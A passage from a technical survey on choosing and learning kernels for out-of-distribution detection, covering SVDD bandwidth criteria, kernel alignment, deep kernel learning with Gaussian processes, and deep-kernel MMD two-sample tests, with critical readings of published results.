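Here D̄² is the mean squared distance between pairs of training points, N is the number of points and δ is √2 × 10⁻⁶, a value that worked in most of their trials. They call this formula the mean criterion. D̄² can be computed from the feature variances in one pass over the data. If the mean and median squared distances are similar, the formula gives a width about a quarter of the median heuristic's for 2,000 points.

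The running example shows how far repeatable rules can disagree:

| Rule | Width from 0 and 4 | More familiar input | Width from −0.5, 0, 3.5 and 4 | More familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median heuristic | 2.8 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out likelihood | 4.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean criterion | 0.77 | 4.5 | 0.62 | 4.5 |

The peak criterion is slower. SVDD training maximises an objective, and the maximum falls as the width grows. *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) chooses the width where the fall first becomes steepest, which is where the second derivative first reaches zero. The rule came from experiments, and the paper offers no theory for it. Plotting a smooth curve of the maximum against the width usually takes a couple of hundred trainings, according to *A new bandwidth selection criterion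 for using SVDD to analyze hyperspectral data* (2018). For large datasets, *Kernel Bandwidth Selection for SVDD* (2016) proposes a version that works on samples.

Kakde and colleagues compared their criterion with three older ones on two-dimensional data, where they could judge the boundary by eye:

| Criterion | What it rewards | Banana | Three clusters | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Widely spread kernel values | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
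| Farthest neighbour | High similarity to the nearest point, low to the farthest | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Maximum distance | Low similarity between the two most distant points | 46 | 77 | 35 |
| Peak | Steepest fall in the training objective | 0.4–1.1 | 1.0–1.25 | 0.75–1.15 |

The peak criterion gave the best boundaries and the coefficient of variation gave fairly good ones. The maximum-distance widths are suspiciously large. The printed formula uses a squared distance where it needs a distance, and correcting this would reduce the width for the banana data from 46 to about 4.4. That is still too wide, because the boundary loses the banana shape at much smaller widths.

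Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the median heuristic on five two-dimensional datasets, including one shaped like a banana and one like a star, and it did poorly on all of them. The mean criterion came close to the peak criterion on four of the datasets, but on the fifth, which had four clusters, it merged two that the peak criterion kept apart.

Larger tests used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Both teams drew random polygons with 5 to 30 corners, sampled 600 training points from inside each, and compared each criterion's F1 score with the best score any width could achieve. The peak criterion always reached more than 90% of the best score, and the mean criterion more than 80%. These are good results for rules that use no outliers, although solid polygons are much simpler than clouds of network features.

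Results on a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements are less reassuring. With 200 training points, the peak criterion gave widths of 16 to 21, which were too large because the best was 11. With 2,000 points in the later paper, it gave 8, which was too small because the best was 17. Compared with the best width, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.238 to 0.229 in the first case and from 0.19 to 0.16 in the second, but SVDD detected the faults badly at every width.

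Another approach keeps some ID data for validation. A narrower kernel makes a tighter boundary, which should exclude more OOD inputs, but if it is too tight it also rejects new ID inputs. Consistency-based selection, as *Online Learning with Regularized Kernel for One-class Classification* (2017) describes it, takes the most complex detector whose rejection rate on M validation points stays below

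η + c√(η(1 − η)/M),

where η is the intended rejection rate and c sets the allowance for chance. With η = 5%, c = 2 and M = 100, the limit is 9.4%. This criterion resembles FPR95 more than the others do, because it fixes the treatment of ID inputs and then makes the accepted region as tight as possible.

### How the criteria fare on real data

Burnaev and colleagues compared SVDD criteria on 96 datasets built from ordinary classification problems. Two of the criteria generate artificial anomalies, spread uniformly around the data, and estimate how many the detector would miss. These did better than two criteria that use no anomalies, one based on the share of support vectors and the other on the mean and variance of the kernel values. But the anomalies in the 96 test sets were also uniform, so they had the same distribution as the artificial ones. In a smaller synthetic test, the real anomalies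 came from a normal distribution, and the uniform artificial ones still led to a reasonable kernel width.

*Active Learning of SVDD Hyperparameter Values* (Trittenbach, Böhm and Assent, 2019) reports a harsher test on 16 outlier-detection datasets, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. A method based on artificial outliers scored 0.00 on 12 of the datasets. A closed formula based on local density scored 0.00 on 11 and gave no valid kernel width on four more. The farthest-neighbour criterion scored 0.00 on seven.

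The width is probably not the main cause of all of these failures. SVDD has a second parameter, C, which controls how many training points may fall outside the boundary. Trittenbach and colleagues set the width by the farthest-neighbour criterion in two runs, one with C fixed at 0.05 and one with C chosen using the labels of 50 random points. Choosing C with labels raised kappa from 0.00 to 0.55 on one dataset, from 0.00 to 0.22 on another, and from 0.11 to 0.18 on average over all 16. Average kappa was 0.22 when they chose both parameters using 50 labels, and 0.29 when they searched using every label. A wrong C mostly misplaces the threshold, which lowers kappa but may do little harm to AUROC. The training data also contained the outliers, up to 44% of a dataset, whereas an OOD detector normally trains on clean ID data. The study is good evidence against using these rules unchecked, but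 weaker evidence that the resulting detectors rank inputs badly.

### Weighted kernels and label agreement

A single width fails when clusters differ in size, as with the large and small crescents described earlier. Multiple kernel learning can combine several widths by fitting the weights in

k(x, x′) = Σₘ wₘ kₘ(x, x′),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The parts may be Gaussian kernels of different widths or kernels on different layers of a network. Five kernels add only four free numbers.

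For a one-class detector, the training objective is not a sensible criterion for choosing these weights. Widening a Gaussian kernel moves all the mapped points closer together, which shrinks the sphere that SVDD fits around them. If the optimiser also sets the weights to make the sphere small, it puts all the weight on the widest candidate kernel. Maximising ordinary likelihood instead always selects the narrowest kernel.

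Kernel alignment chooses weights using labels. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the matrix yyᵀ contains 1 where two labels agree and −1 where they differ. The alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the kernel matrix K, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

A = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ yᵢ yⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖yyᵀ‖).

*A Mean-Field Theory for Kernel Alignment with Random Features* (2019) describes a two-stage method that first finds kernel weights by alignment and then uses the combined kernel in a standard learner. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) centres the kernels first, because alignment without centring correlates poorly with performance. But if all the data belong to one class, every entry of the label matrix yyᵀ is 1, and an infinitely wide kernel fits it perfectly. Centring turns this matrix into zeros, so it does not help. The method therefore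 needs either artificial outliers as negative examples or the classes within the ID data as labels.

Sinha and Duchi's algorithm, published in 2016, applies alignment to random Fourier features, which makes it a candidate for tuning the KPCA detector. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Draw N random features φₘ, as for an ordinary Gaussian kernel.
2. Give each feature the score vₘ = (Σᵢ yᵢ φₘ(xᵢ))², which is large if the feature differs consistently between the classes.
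3. Choose weights qₘ that add up to one and maximise Σₘ qₘvₘ, while staying within a set distance of the uniform weights 1/N.
4. Sample a smaller set of features according to the weights and train on those.

The sum in step 3 equals Σᵢⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Kᵢⱼ for the reweighted kernel, so maximising it favours a kernel that is larger for pairs with the same label than for pairs with different labels. Without the limit on the weights, the optimiser would put all the weight on the highest-scoring feature. Sinha and Duchi mainly measured the weights' distance from uniform by the χ²-divergence, which adds up squared deviations.

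The benefit is mostly efficiency. In *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior* (2018), the algorithm improved prediction when it kept few features, but ordinary random features did just as well when there were many. *Not-So-Random Features* (2017) notes that in high dimensions the initial pool may contain no informative features, and reweighting can't create them. Training on class labels could also hurt OOD detection, because it favors features that separate the known classes. A feature that is the same for cats and dogs loses weight even if it would have helped detect an unfamiliar animal.

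### A fitted kernel on a walking robot

Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, fitted Fourier features to the movements of a four-legged robot. Their model predicts the robot's next position and heading from its current ones and the speed commands. Gaussian kernels depend only on the difference between two inputs, which assumes that the dynamics vary in the same way everywhere. The fitted kernel drops this assumption:

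k(z, z′) = Σⱼ vⱼ cos(ωⱼᵀz + φⱼ) cos(ωⱼᵀz′ + φⱼ).

An optimiser chooses the frequencies ωⱼ, phases φⱼ and amplitudes so that a weighted sum of the cosines reproduces a nominal model, an approximate description of the robot such as a simulator. The variances vⱼ are proportional to the fitted amplitudes. The experiment used ten minutes of data from the real robot walking in circles on flat ground instead of a simulator.

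At each step, the monitor simulates 20 possible paths over the next three seconds and computes their average squared error against the observed path. It treats a large error as OOD. The monitor therefore needs to observe the outcome, whereas a score based on GP variance needs only the input.

Marco and colleagues compared the fitted kernel with a Matérn kernel, a standard distance-based kernel that allows rougher functions than the Gaussian. They trained both models on the same walking data. The figures are the share of time steps each monitor classified as OOD.

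| Kernel | Normal walking | Pulled by a rope | Rocky ground | Poked with a pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Fourier features | 1.8% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 79.0% |
| Matérn | 87% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 97.3% |

The Matérn monitor raises the alarm almost all the time, even during normal walking. The fitted kernel separates normal from disturbed walking far better. Some of its apparent misses are correct, since the rope was slack for part of the path. But both monitors used a cut-off of 0.5 on a rescaled error. Setting each threshold to accept 95% of normal walking would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap.

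The fitted kernel also has many parameters. It uses 1,500 features, each with five frequencies, a phase and an amplitude, which makes 10,500 parameters for each of the three predicted quantities. The ten minutes of training data contain about 6,000 time steps. Marco and colleagues penalise large frequencies to limit overfitting, but the argument that a single width has little room to overfit doesn't apply to a kernel this large.

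## The case for learning the kernel with a neural network

The fitted kernels described so far use fixed inputs, either raw measurements or features from a classifier trained for another purpose. Deep kernel learning (DKL) instead trains a neural network to produce the features that the kernel compares. Its supporters argue that a network can learn a better measure of similarity than raw distance, and that a GP on top of the network supplies the uncertainty a detector needs.

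### Why distance between pixels misleads

In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) illustrate the problem with photographs of faces. They rotated each face at random by up to 90 degrees in either direction and trained models to predict the angle, using 30 people for training and 10 others for testing. Photographs of two people at the same angle can differ in most of their pixels, so a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels assigns them a low similarity at any useful width. A GP with this kernel had a typical error of 16.3 degrees, compared with 6.1 degrees for a GP with a deep kernel. The comparison favours the deep kernel, however, because that model trained on 12,000 labelled images and the ordinary GP could handle only 1,000.

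The learned similarity is clearer in a plot of kernel values between 400 test faces, sorted by angle. The deep kernel gives high values to faces at similar angles and low values to the rest, while the pixel kernel shows hardly any pattern. The network has learned to ignore who is in the picture. This helps predict the angle, but a detector using the same kernel would probably fail to flag an unfamiliar person.

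Wilson and colleagues also argue that multiple kernel learning does not solve the problem, because a weighted sum of standard kernels still depends on standard distances. *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the same reason for using DKL on speech, where standard kernels often fail to capture similarity of meaning.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton put a GP on network features in 2008, before the approach had its current name. They trained the network mainly on unlabelled data and reached an error of 6.4 degrees on the face task. Calandra and colleagues trained a network and a GP together in 2014. Both methods could handle only a few thousand training points. The 2015 paper made the combination practical for large regression datasets, with up to two million points.

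### The deep kernel and its objective

A deep kernel applies an ordinary kernel, called the base kernel, to the output of a network h with weights w:

k_deep(x, x′) = k(h(x; w), h(x′; w)).

With a Gaussian base kernel this is exp(−γ‖h(x; w) − h(x′; w)‖²). The optimiser fits w, γ and the noise variance σ² together by maximising the log marginal likelihood of the n training targets y:

L = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

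K holds the deep kernel's values for all pairs of training points. The first term measures data fit. It is low when the targets vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely, for instance when the kernel treats two inputs as nearly identical but their targets are very different. The second term penalises complexity. Its determinant is small when the kernel treats the training points as similar and large when it treats them all as unrelated, which allows the GP to fit almost any set of targets. The last term is constant.

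Two training points are enough to show how the terms interact. Suppose that σ² = 0.1 and the network can make the points' similarity either 0 or 0.9. The log marginal likelihood is then:

| Targets | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −2.84 | −1.88 |
| 1 and −1 | −2.84 | −6.38 |

The targets shape the kernel through their effect on the data fit. Raising the similarity improves the complexity term by 0.55 in both rows. When the targets agree, the fit improves too, so the optimiser moves the two points closer together. When they disagree, the fit worsens by far more than the complexity term improves, so the optimiser keeps the points apart.

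The gradient reaches the network's weights in three stages. Writing A for K + σ²I, the derivative of L with respect to the kernel matrix is

∂L/∂K = ½(A⁻¹yyᵀA⁻¹ − A⁻¹).

A positive entry means that making that pair more similar would raise the likelihood. The next stage converts this into a direction in feature space. For the Gaussian kernel,

∂k/∂h(x) = −2γ k (h(x) − h(x′)),

so a positive entry pulls the two feature vectors straight towards each other and a negative one pushes them apart. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result from the features to the weights. Pairs many lengthscales apart have a k near zero and hardly affect the gradient, so training can stall if the initial lengthscale is much too short.

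Wilson and colleagues say this objective calibrates the model's complexity without regularisation or cross-validation, but other researchers dispute this for networks with many weights. On all 16 regression datasets they tested, DKL matched or beat the same network trained alone. On one dataset of 40,000 points, the network's error was 0.11, while DKL's was 0.05 with a Gaussian base kernel and 0.03 with a more flexible one. On two datasets, the best of several kernels without a network did better than DKL. These results are prediction errors, and the paper did not test OOD detection.

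### Classification and large datasets

The exact marginal likelihood has three drawbacks for an image classifier. Computing it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points. It does not split into a sum over those points, so the optimiser cannot work through the data in small batches. It also has no closed form when the targets are class labels. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016) addresses all three by replacing the exact objective with a lower bound.

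The bound relies on M inducing points, a small set of locations z₁, …, z_M that stand in for the full dataset. They resemble the landmarks of the Nyström method but need not be training points, and many versions let the optimiser move them. The vector u holds the GP's unknown values at these locations. Before training, u has the normal distribution p(u) that the kernel implies. Training fits a second normal distribution, q(u) = N(a, S), called the variational distribution, which approximates what the labels reveal about u. The objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

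ELBO = Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)) ≤ log p(y).

The first term rewards values of f that give the correct labels high probability. In classification, f has one value per class and a softmax turns these values into probabilities. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior p. Only the first term involves the training data, and it is a sum. With a random minibatch of B examples, the optimiser can therefore estimate the ELBO as

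(n/B) Σ_{i in batch} E_q[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

The expectation has no closed form for a softmax, so the algorithm estimates it by drawing random samples of u from q. Wilson and colleagues found that one sample per step was enough. The algorithm then computes gradients for a, S, the kernel parameters and the network weights together.

The ELBO can rise because the kernel makes the labels more probable, or because q becomes a better approximation to the posterior while the marginal likelihood stays the same. A higher ELBO therefore does not prove that the kernel is better, even when kernels are judged by marginal likelihood.

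In the 2016 model, the network produces as many features as there are classes. A separate GP acts on each feature, and a learned matrix mixes their outputs into class scores. This makes the computation fast but restricts the kernel, because each class score is a sum of functions of single features. Suppose that the training data have feature vectors (0, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and a new input lands at (4, 4). For any such sum f,

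f(4, 4) = f(4, 0) + f(0, 4) − f(0, 0).

The three values on the right determine the fourth, so a GP conditioned on their exact values has zero variance at (4, 4). A Gaussian kernel on both features together, with a lengthscale of 1, gives almost the maximum variance there. The additive kernel thus assigns low variance to new combinations of familiar feature values, which is a weakness if OOD inputs differ from the training data mainly in how their features combine.

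### From training to an OOD score

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, give a complete procedure for image classifiers, which they call DUE. It uses a single GP input of 640 features rather than one GP per feature:

1. Pass a random subset of the training images through the untrained network. Cluster the features with k-means and use the M cluster centres as the first inducing points. Set the first lengthscale to the average distance between the features.
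2. For each minibatch, compute the features, the GP's output and the ELBO, and update the network, the kernel parameters, the inducing points and q(u) together.
3. For a new input, run the network once and compute the mean and variance of f for each class.
4. Draw samples of f, turn each into class probabilities with a softmax and average them. Score the input by minus the entropy of the average.
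5. Set the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass.

The last step is standard for a detector, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report AUROC. DUE also constrains the network to roughly preserve distances, because deep kernels are prone to feature collapse. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) still calls this tendency notorious.

The variance in step 3 is

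v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀK_Z⁻¹k_x + k_xᵀK_Z⁻¹SK_Z⁻¹k_x,

where k_x holds the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K_Z those among the inducing points. As in an exact GP, the variance returns to k(x, x) far from all of these points, however large the training set was. A GP built on random Fourier features lacks this safeguard. It is a linear model with a fixed number of weights, and enough data pin down all the weights. In a one-dimensional example, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that such a GP was very uncertain between two groups of training points when it had 1,000 points, but confident in the same gap when it had a million. The inducing-point GP stayed uncertain in both cases.

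The detector does not threshold this variance directly, however. Its score is minus the predictive entropy,

S(x) = Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c,

where p̄_c is the averaged probability of class c. The two quantities can disagree. With ten classes, an ordinary photograph that the model finds equally likely to be a cat or a dog has an entropy of 0.69. An unfamiliar input to which the model gives a 90% probability of one class, with the rest spread evenly, has an entropy of only 0.54 and so counts as more familiar. Variance could in principle separate the two, because it measures distance from the inducing points rather than disagreement between classes.

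DUE does use variance for regression, which has no class probabilities. On data from an infant health programme, van Amersfoort and colleagues predicted the effect of treatment and referred the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. The error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they referred 10% at random. An ensemble of five networks improved less, from 1.14 with random referral to 0.76. This shows that the variance identifies cases with large errors, though not all of those cases are OOD.

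A deep kernel is also faster than an ensemble, because it runs one network and a small calculation on each input instead of several networks. With ten inducing points on CIFAR-10, DUE took 1 minute 47 seconds per training epoch, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for the same network with an ordinary softmax output. DUE distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 95.8%, against 93.2% for the softmax network and 96.7% for an ensemble of five. DUE adds both a GP and a constraint on the network, so its gain over the softmax network can't be attributed to the GP alone.

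### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

Researchers use the name DKL for different ways of training, which do not give the optimiser the same control over the kernel.

With a frozen network, only the GP's own parameters change. The optimiser can fit γ, or fit one lengthscale per feature to set how much each existing feature matters. It cannot recover a feature that the network has discarded or undo feature collapse. The effect on the kernel is close to that of fitting a few parameters to ID data by maximising the marginal likelihood.

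Fine-tuning starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, fits a GP to its features and then updates the network and the GP together. The optimiser can change all the weights, but it starts from features that already separate the classes well. Both papers by Wilson and colleagues use this method.

Methods that train from scratch, such as DUE, optimise the ELBO from the first step, so no earlier classification loss shapes the features. This gives the optimiser the most freedom, which can help or hurt. None of these methods includes OOD inputs in the objective, so even when every weight can change, no gradient directly pushes unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones.

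The 2016 paper allows a comparison between frozen and fine-tuned networks. The figures are classification accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Network alone | Frozen network with GP | Joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | 77.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Connect4 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 84.1 |
| Covtype | 82.4 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SVHN | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.3 |

Adding a GP to a frozen network gains less than one percentage point on every dataset. On Connect4 and Covtype, most of the improvement comes from changing the network. Some of that improvement could be due to longer training rather than the GP objective. On the airline data, for example, Wilson and colleagues trained the network alone for about half an hour and the full model for about four hours. As in the 2015 paper, they measured prediction, not OOD detection.

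How a model is trained can matter as much as which model it is. When van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with the 2016 model, they trained both from scratch, so their figures for the 2016 model do not reflect its original training method. In *SIKA-GP*, Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026) report that the 2016 model converged poorly on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, unless they started from a pre-trained network. Their own model reached an accuracy of 76.9% when trained from scratch and 76.6% when fine-tuned. Training from scratch gave worse probabilities, however, with a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 1.25, against 0.94 with fine-tuning. That difference could matter to a detector that scores inputs by the entropy of those probabilities.

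### A Gaussian process on a frozen classifier

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, built a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged. They fit a separate Gaussian process (GP) for each class to the 32 output features of an intermediate layer. The GP for class c trains only on examples of that class and learns to predict the classifier's logit for c rather than the label. Its kernel has one lengthscale per feature and an overall scale τ², so maximum likelihood sets 33 kernel parameters per class, without OOD data.

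A familiar input should get a high predicted logit, around 10 in their illustration, with a small variance. Far from the training features, the prediction falls back to the prior mean of zero and the variance grows. The detector looks up the class c that the network predicts for the new input x and compares the GP's prediction there, N(μ, v), with its prediction N(μᵢ, vᵢ) for each held-out ID example xᵢ of that class. The score is minus the average KL divergence:

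S(x) = −(1/m) Σᵢ [ ½ log(vᵢ/v) + (v + (μ − μᵢ)²)/(2vᵢ) − ½ ].

The m examples, which also set the threshold for each class, must be held out because a noise-free GP has zero variance at its own training points. The printed formula omits the ½ before the logarithm, so an input with the right mean but twice the usual variance would look more familiar than one that matches the ID prediction exactly.

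This score depends heavily on the GP's mean. If a typical ID prediction has mean 10 and variance 1, and an unfamiliar input has mean 0 and variance 4, the divergence is 50.8, of which 50 comes from the difference in means.

The features limit what the detector can find. Chen and colleagues prove that it flags any input whose features lie far enough from the training features, after scaling by the fitted lengthscales. This guarantee does not apply if the frozen network places an OOD input close to the training data. The lengthscales can also hide a difference, because a feature that hardly affects the logit within a class tends to get a long lengthscale. The detector then nearly ignores that feature, even if it would have distinguished the OOD input from the training data.

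Chen and colleagues tested the detector with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as ID data and then with ten ImageNet classes. The figures are FPR95, the percentage of OOD inputs that the detectors failed to reject.

| Detector | MNIST against FashionMNIST | MNIST against three other sets (average) | ImageNet classes against six sets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP per class | 24.4 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
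| Energy | 38.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| VOS | 49.2 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| ODIN | 94.1 | 98.3 | 52.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 65.8 | 100.0 | 40.1 |

Energy is the logit-based confidence score described earlier. VOS trains the classifier with synthetic outliers, and ODIN slightly perturbs each input, then scores it with a rescaled softmax. The GP's best result is on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing that resemble MNIST images more than ordinary photographs do. It wrongly accepts 24.4% of these pictures, compared with 38.9% for the next best detector.

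On the ImageNet classes, the GP does worse than ODIN on all six OOD sets. The Mahalanobis detector has the lowest average, but it used OOD labels to set its decision rule in this test, so we should not expect the GP to match it. The comparison with the energy score is doubtful because the energy score's AUROC on the ImageNet classes is between 2% and 9%, so it ranks almost every pair of in-distribution and OOD inputs in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to between 91% and 98%. VOS has the same problem on the ImageNet classes, and ODIN has it on MNIST. A sign error in the tests would explain all three results, so the GP's large lead in these three comparisons is weak evidence.

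The AUROC figures for the GP are not comparable either. Each one equals the average of the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs rejected at a single threshold. The figures therefore change when Chen and colleagues move the threshold, whereas a true AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. The results support the modest conclusion that a GP fitted to ID data alone can work well when the frozen features already separate ID and OOD inputs, as they visibly do for MNIST.

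### Deep kernels on language models

A language model can also serve as the network in a deep kernel. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) uses one to turn descriptions of chemical experiments into features for a GP, which helps choose the next experiment. This application requires estimates of where the model is uncertain, but it is not OOD detection.

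Zhao and colleagues did test detection. They put a GP layer on DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained it to sort requests from the CLINC150 dataset into 150 intents. The OOD inputs were requests that fit none of the intents, and the score was again based on predictive entropy. Their GP layer applies a Laplacian kernel to each feature and adds the results, so it has the same weakness with new combinations of familiar values. It also fixes the inducing points on a regular grid. With 129 grid points per feature, only nine terms per feature are non-zero for any given input, so each pass takes little compute and the model can average more random samples.

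The new model had an AUROC of 85.9%. The 2016 model by Wilson and colleagues reached 84.1% in the same test, and a slower version of the new model reached 84.9%. Each figure varied by about 0.8 points between runs, so the differences are small. The gain in speed is clearer, since the new model took 3.4 minutes per training epoch and the 2016 model took 9.4. All three models are deep kernels, and the test did not include DistilBERT's ordinary softmax output, so it cannot show whether a deep kernel helps to detect unfamiliar requests at all.

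## The case for training the kernel against contrasting data

Maximising the marginal likelihood fits the kernel to the training targets, but a detector uses the kernel to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Some researchers argue for optimising this separation directly, which requires a second sample to contrast with the ID data. Kernel alignment also uses a contrast, but only between the known classes, based on their labels.

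Training the kernel against contrasting data is most developed for two-sample tests, which check whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. A team monitoring a deployed classifier, for example, can use one to compare recent inputs with the training data.

### A deep kernel for comparing batches

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, combined MMD with a deep kernel. Given n points xᵢ from one distribution and n points yᵢ from the other, they estimate the squared MMD as

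M = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

M is large when points resemble their own sample more than the other one. If the distributions are the same, it averages zero.

The kernel has two parts:

k(x, x′) = [(1 − ε) κ(h(x), h(x′)) + ε] q(x, x′).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features from a network h, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser sets ε, both lengthscales and the network's weights. If feature collapse makes κ equal 1 for two different inputs, their similarity is q(x, x′), which is still less than 1. However, raw distance may be a poor way to tell them apart.

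The network lets the kernel's shape vary from place to place. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Blob, a dataset with two distributions. The first has nine round clusters on a grid. The second has the same cluster centres, but most of its clusters are stretched diagonally, some in one direction and some in the other. A Gaussian kernel needs many points to pick up the difference because it has the same round shape everywhere, whereas the deep kernel can take a different shape at each cluster.

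### The test-power criterion

Simply maximising M does not maximise the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, because multiplying the kernel by ten also multiplies M by ten without changing the test. Liu and colleagues instead maximise a ratio that Sutherland and colleagues proposed in 2017:

J = MMD² / σ,

where σ/√n is approximately the standard deviation of M when the distributions differ. They estimate σ² by

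σ̂² = 4 Varᵢ(H̄ᵢ) + λ, with H̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ.

The small constant λ prevents division by zero. If the test reports a difference whenever nM exceeds a threshold r, its power for large n is approximately

Φ(√n J − r/(√n σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so with enough data the kernel with the highest J gives the most powerful test.

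Suppose one kernel has an MMD² of 0.02 and a σ of 0.4, while another has 0.01 and 0.1. Maximising MMD would select the first kernel, while maximising J would select the second, whose J is 0.1 compared with 0.05 for the first. With 400 points per sample, the expected signal is one standard deviation for the first kernel and two for the second.

The criterion also works for simpler kernels. It can fit the width of a Gaussian kernel or the weights in a sum of fixed kernels. Solving a standard quadratic programme gives the best weights exactly.

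### Why the test needs held-out data

The full test has five steps:

1. Split each sample into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train the kernel on the training parts by gradient ascent on the estimate of J.
3. Fix the kernel and compute M on the held-out parts.
4. Pool the held-out points, reassign them at random to the two samples and recompute M. Repeat this many times.
5. Report a difference if at most 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the original one.

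If the distributions are the same, which sample each held-out point belongs to is arbitrary. The original M is then like any of the shuffled values, so the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

Testing on the training points would invalidate this argument. If both samples come from the same distribution but a large network has memorised which point belongs to which sample, M is very large on those points. Shuffling destroys the match with the memorised pattern, so nearly all the shuffled values are smaller and the test falsely detects a difference. The false-alarm rate could approach 100%. A valid test on the same data would require retraining the kernel after every shuffle.

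Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the test. Liu and colleagues proved that the selected kernel approaches the best one as the training sample grows, provided that the optimiser succeeds. Their analysis also suggests that the training set should grow roughly as the three-quarter power of the total, so most of a large dataset should go to testing. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) avoids the split by training the features on a related dataset. Liu and colleagues object that these features may not suit the difference being tested for, which is hard to know in advance.

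### Results on batches

The main baseline in the 2020 experiments is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, with its width fitted by the same criterion. Liu and colleagues say that fitting the width this way works better than the usual rules of thumb. The figures are power in percent, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Comparison | Held-out points per sample | Fitted Gaussian | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
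| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| Same | 8,000 | 92.3 | 95.2 |
| Real and generated MNIST digits | 200 | 18.8 | 55.5 |
| Same | 400 | 36.3 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 31.6 | 74.4 |

CIFAR-10.1 is a later test set meant to match CIFAR-10's. The deep kernel has a large advantage on images, but on the particle data its advantage over the fitted Gaussian is not statistically significant. Its false-alarm rates on the particle data and the digits were between 3.7% and 6.9%, close to the intended 5%.

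The deep kernel needs more data than the table suggests, because training it took about as many additional points as the table lists. The experiments also don't include a Gaussian kernel on a classifier's penultimate features, which is what a hand-made OOD detector normally uses.

An ablation on four datasets supports the power criterion. The same deep kernel had an average power of 76.1% when trained to maximise J, 64.6% when trained to maximise MMD and 59.7% when its features came from training a classifier to tell the samples apart. Replacing the two-part kernel with a Gaussian on the learned features, still trained on J, only lowered the average to 72.7%, so the objective mattered more than the exact form of the kernel.

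Researchers have since applied the approach to other problems. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) uses the power of such tests to learn fair representations. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) trains deep kernels to audit which data went into an image generator. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) builds on a related deep test. *USAD* (2026) treats detecting adversarial images (images an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier) as a two-sample problem. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) gives finite-sample power guarantees for a faster test with deep kernels.

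A trained kernel can do worse than an untrained one when the batch is small. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou et al., 2026) compared a trained deep kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose width was set by the median heuristic. Both used a classifier's penultimate features to distinguish adversarial CIFAR-10 images from 100 clean ones. With four adversarial images, the deep kernel had a power of 20.6% and the Gaussian 51.9%. With 14, the figures were 66.2% and 99.1%. With two, the deep kernel could not run, because splitting the batch leaves one image for training and one for testing, and the estimate needs pairs. The median heuristic does not always work well either. On Blob, with 50 points in the small batch and 4,000 in the other, the Gaussian's power was 5.8%, barely above the false-alarm rate, and the deep kernel's was only 8.7%.

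### Learned kernels in Alibi Detect

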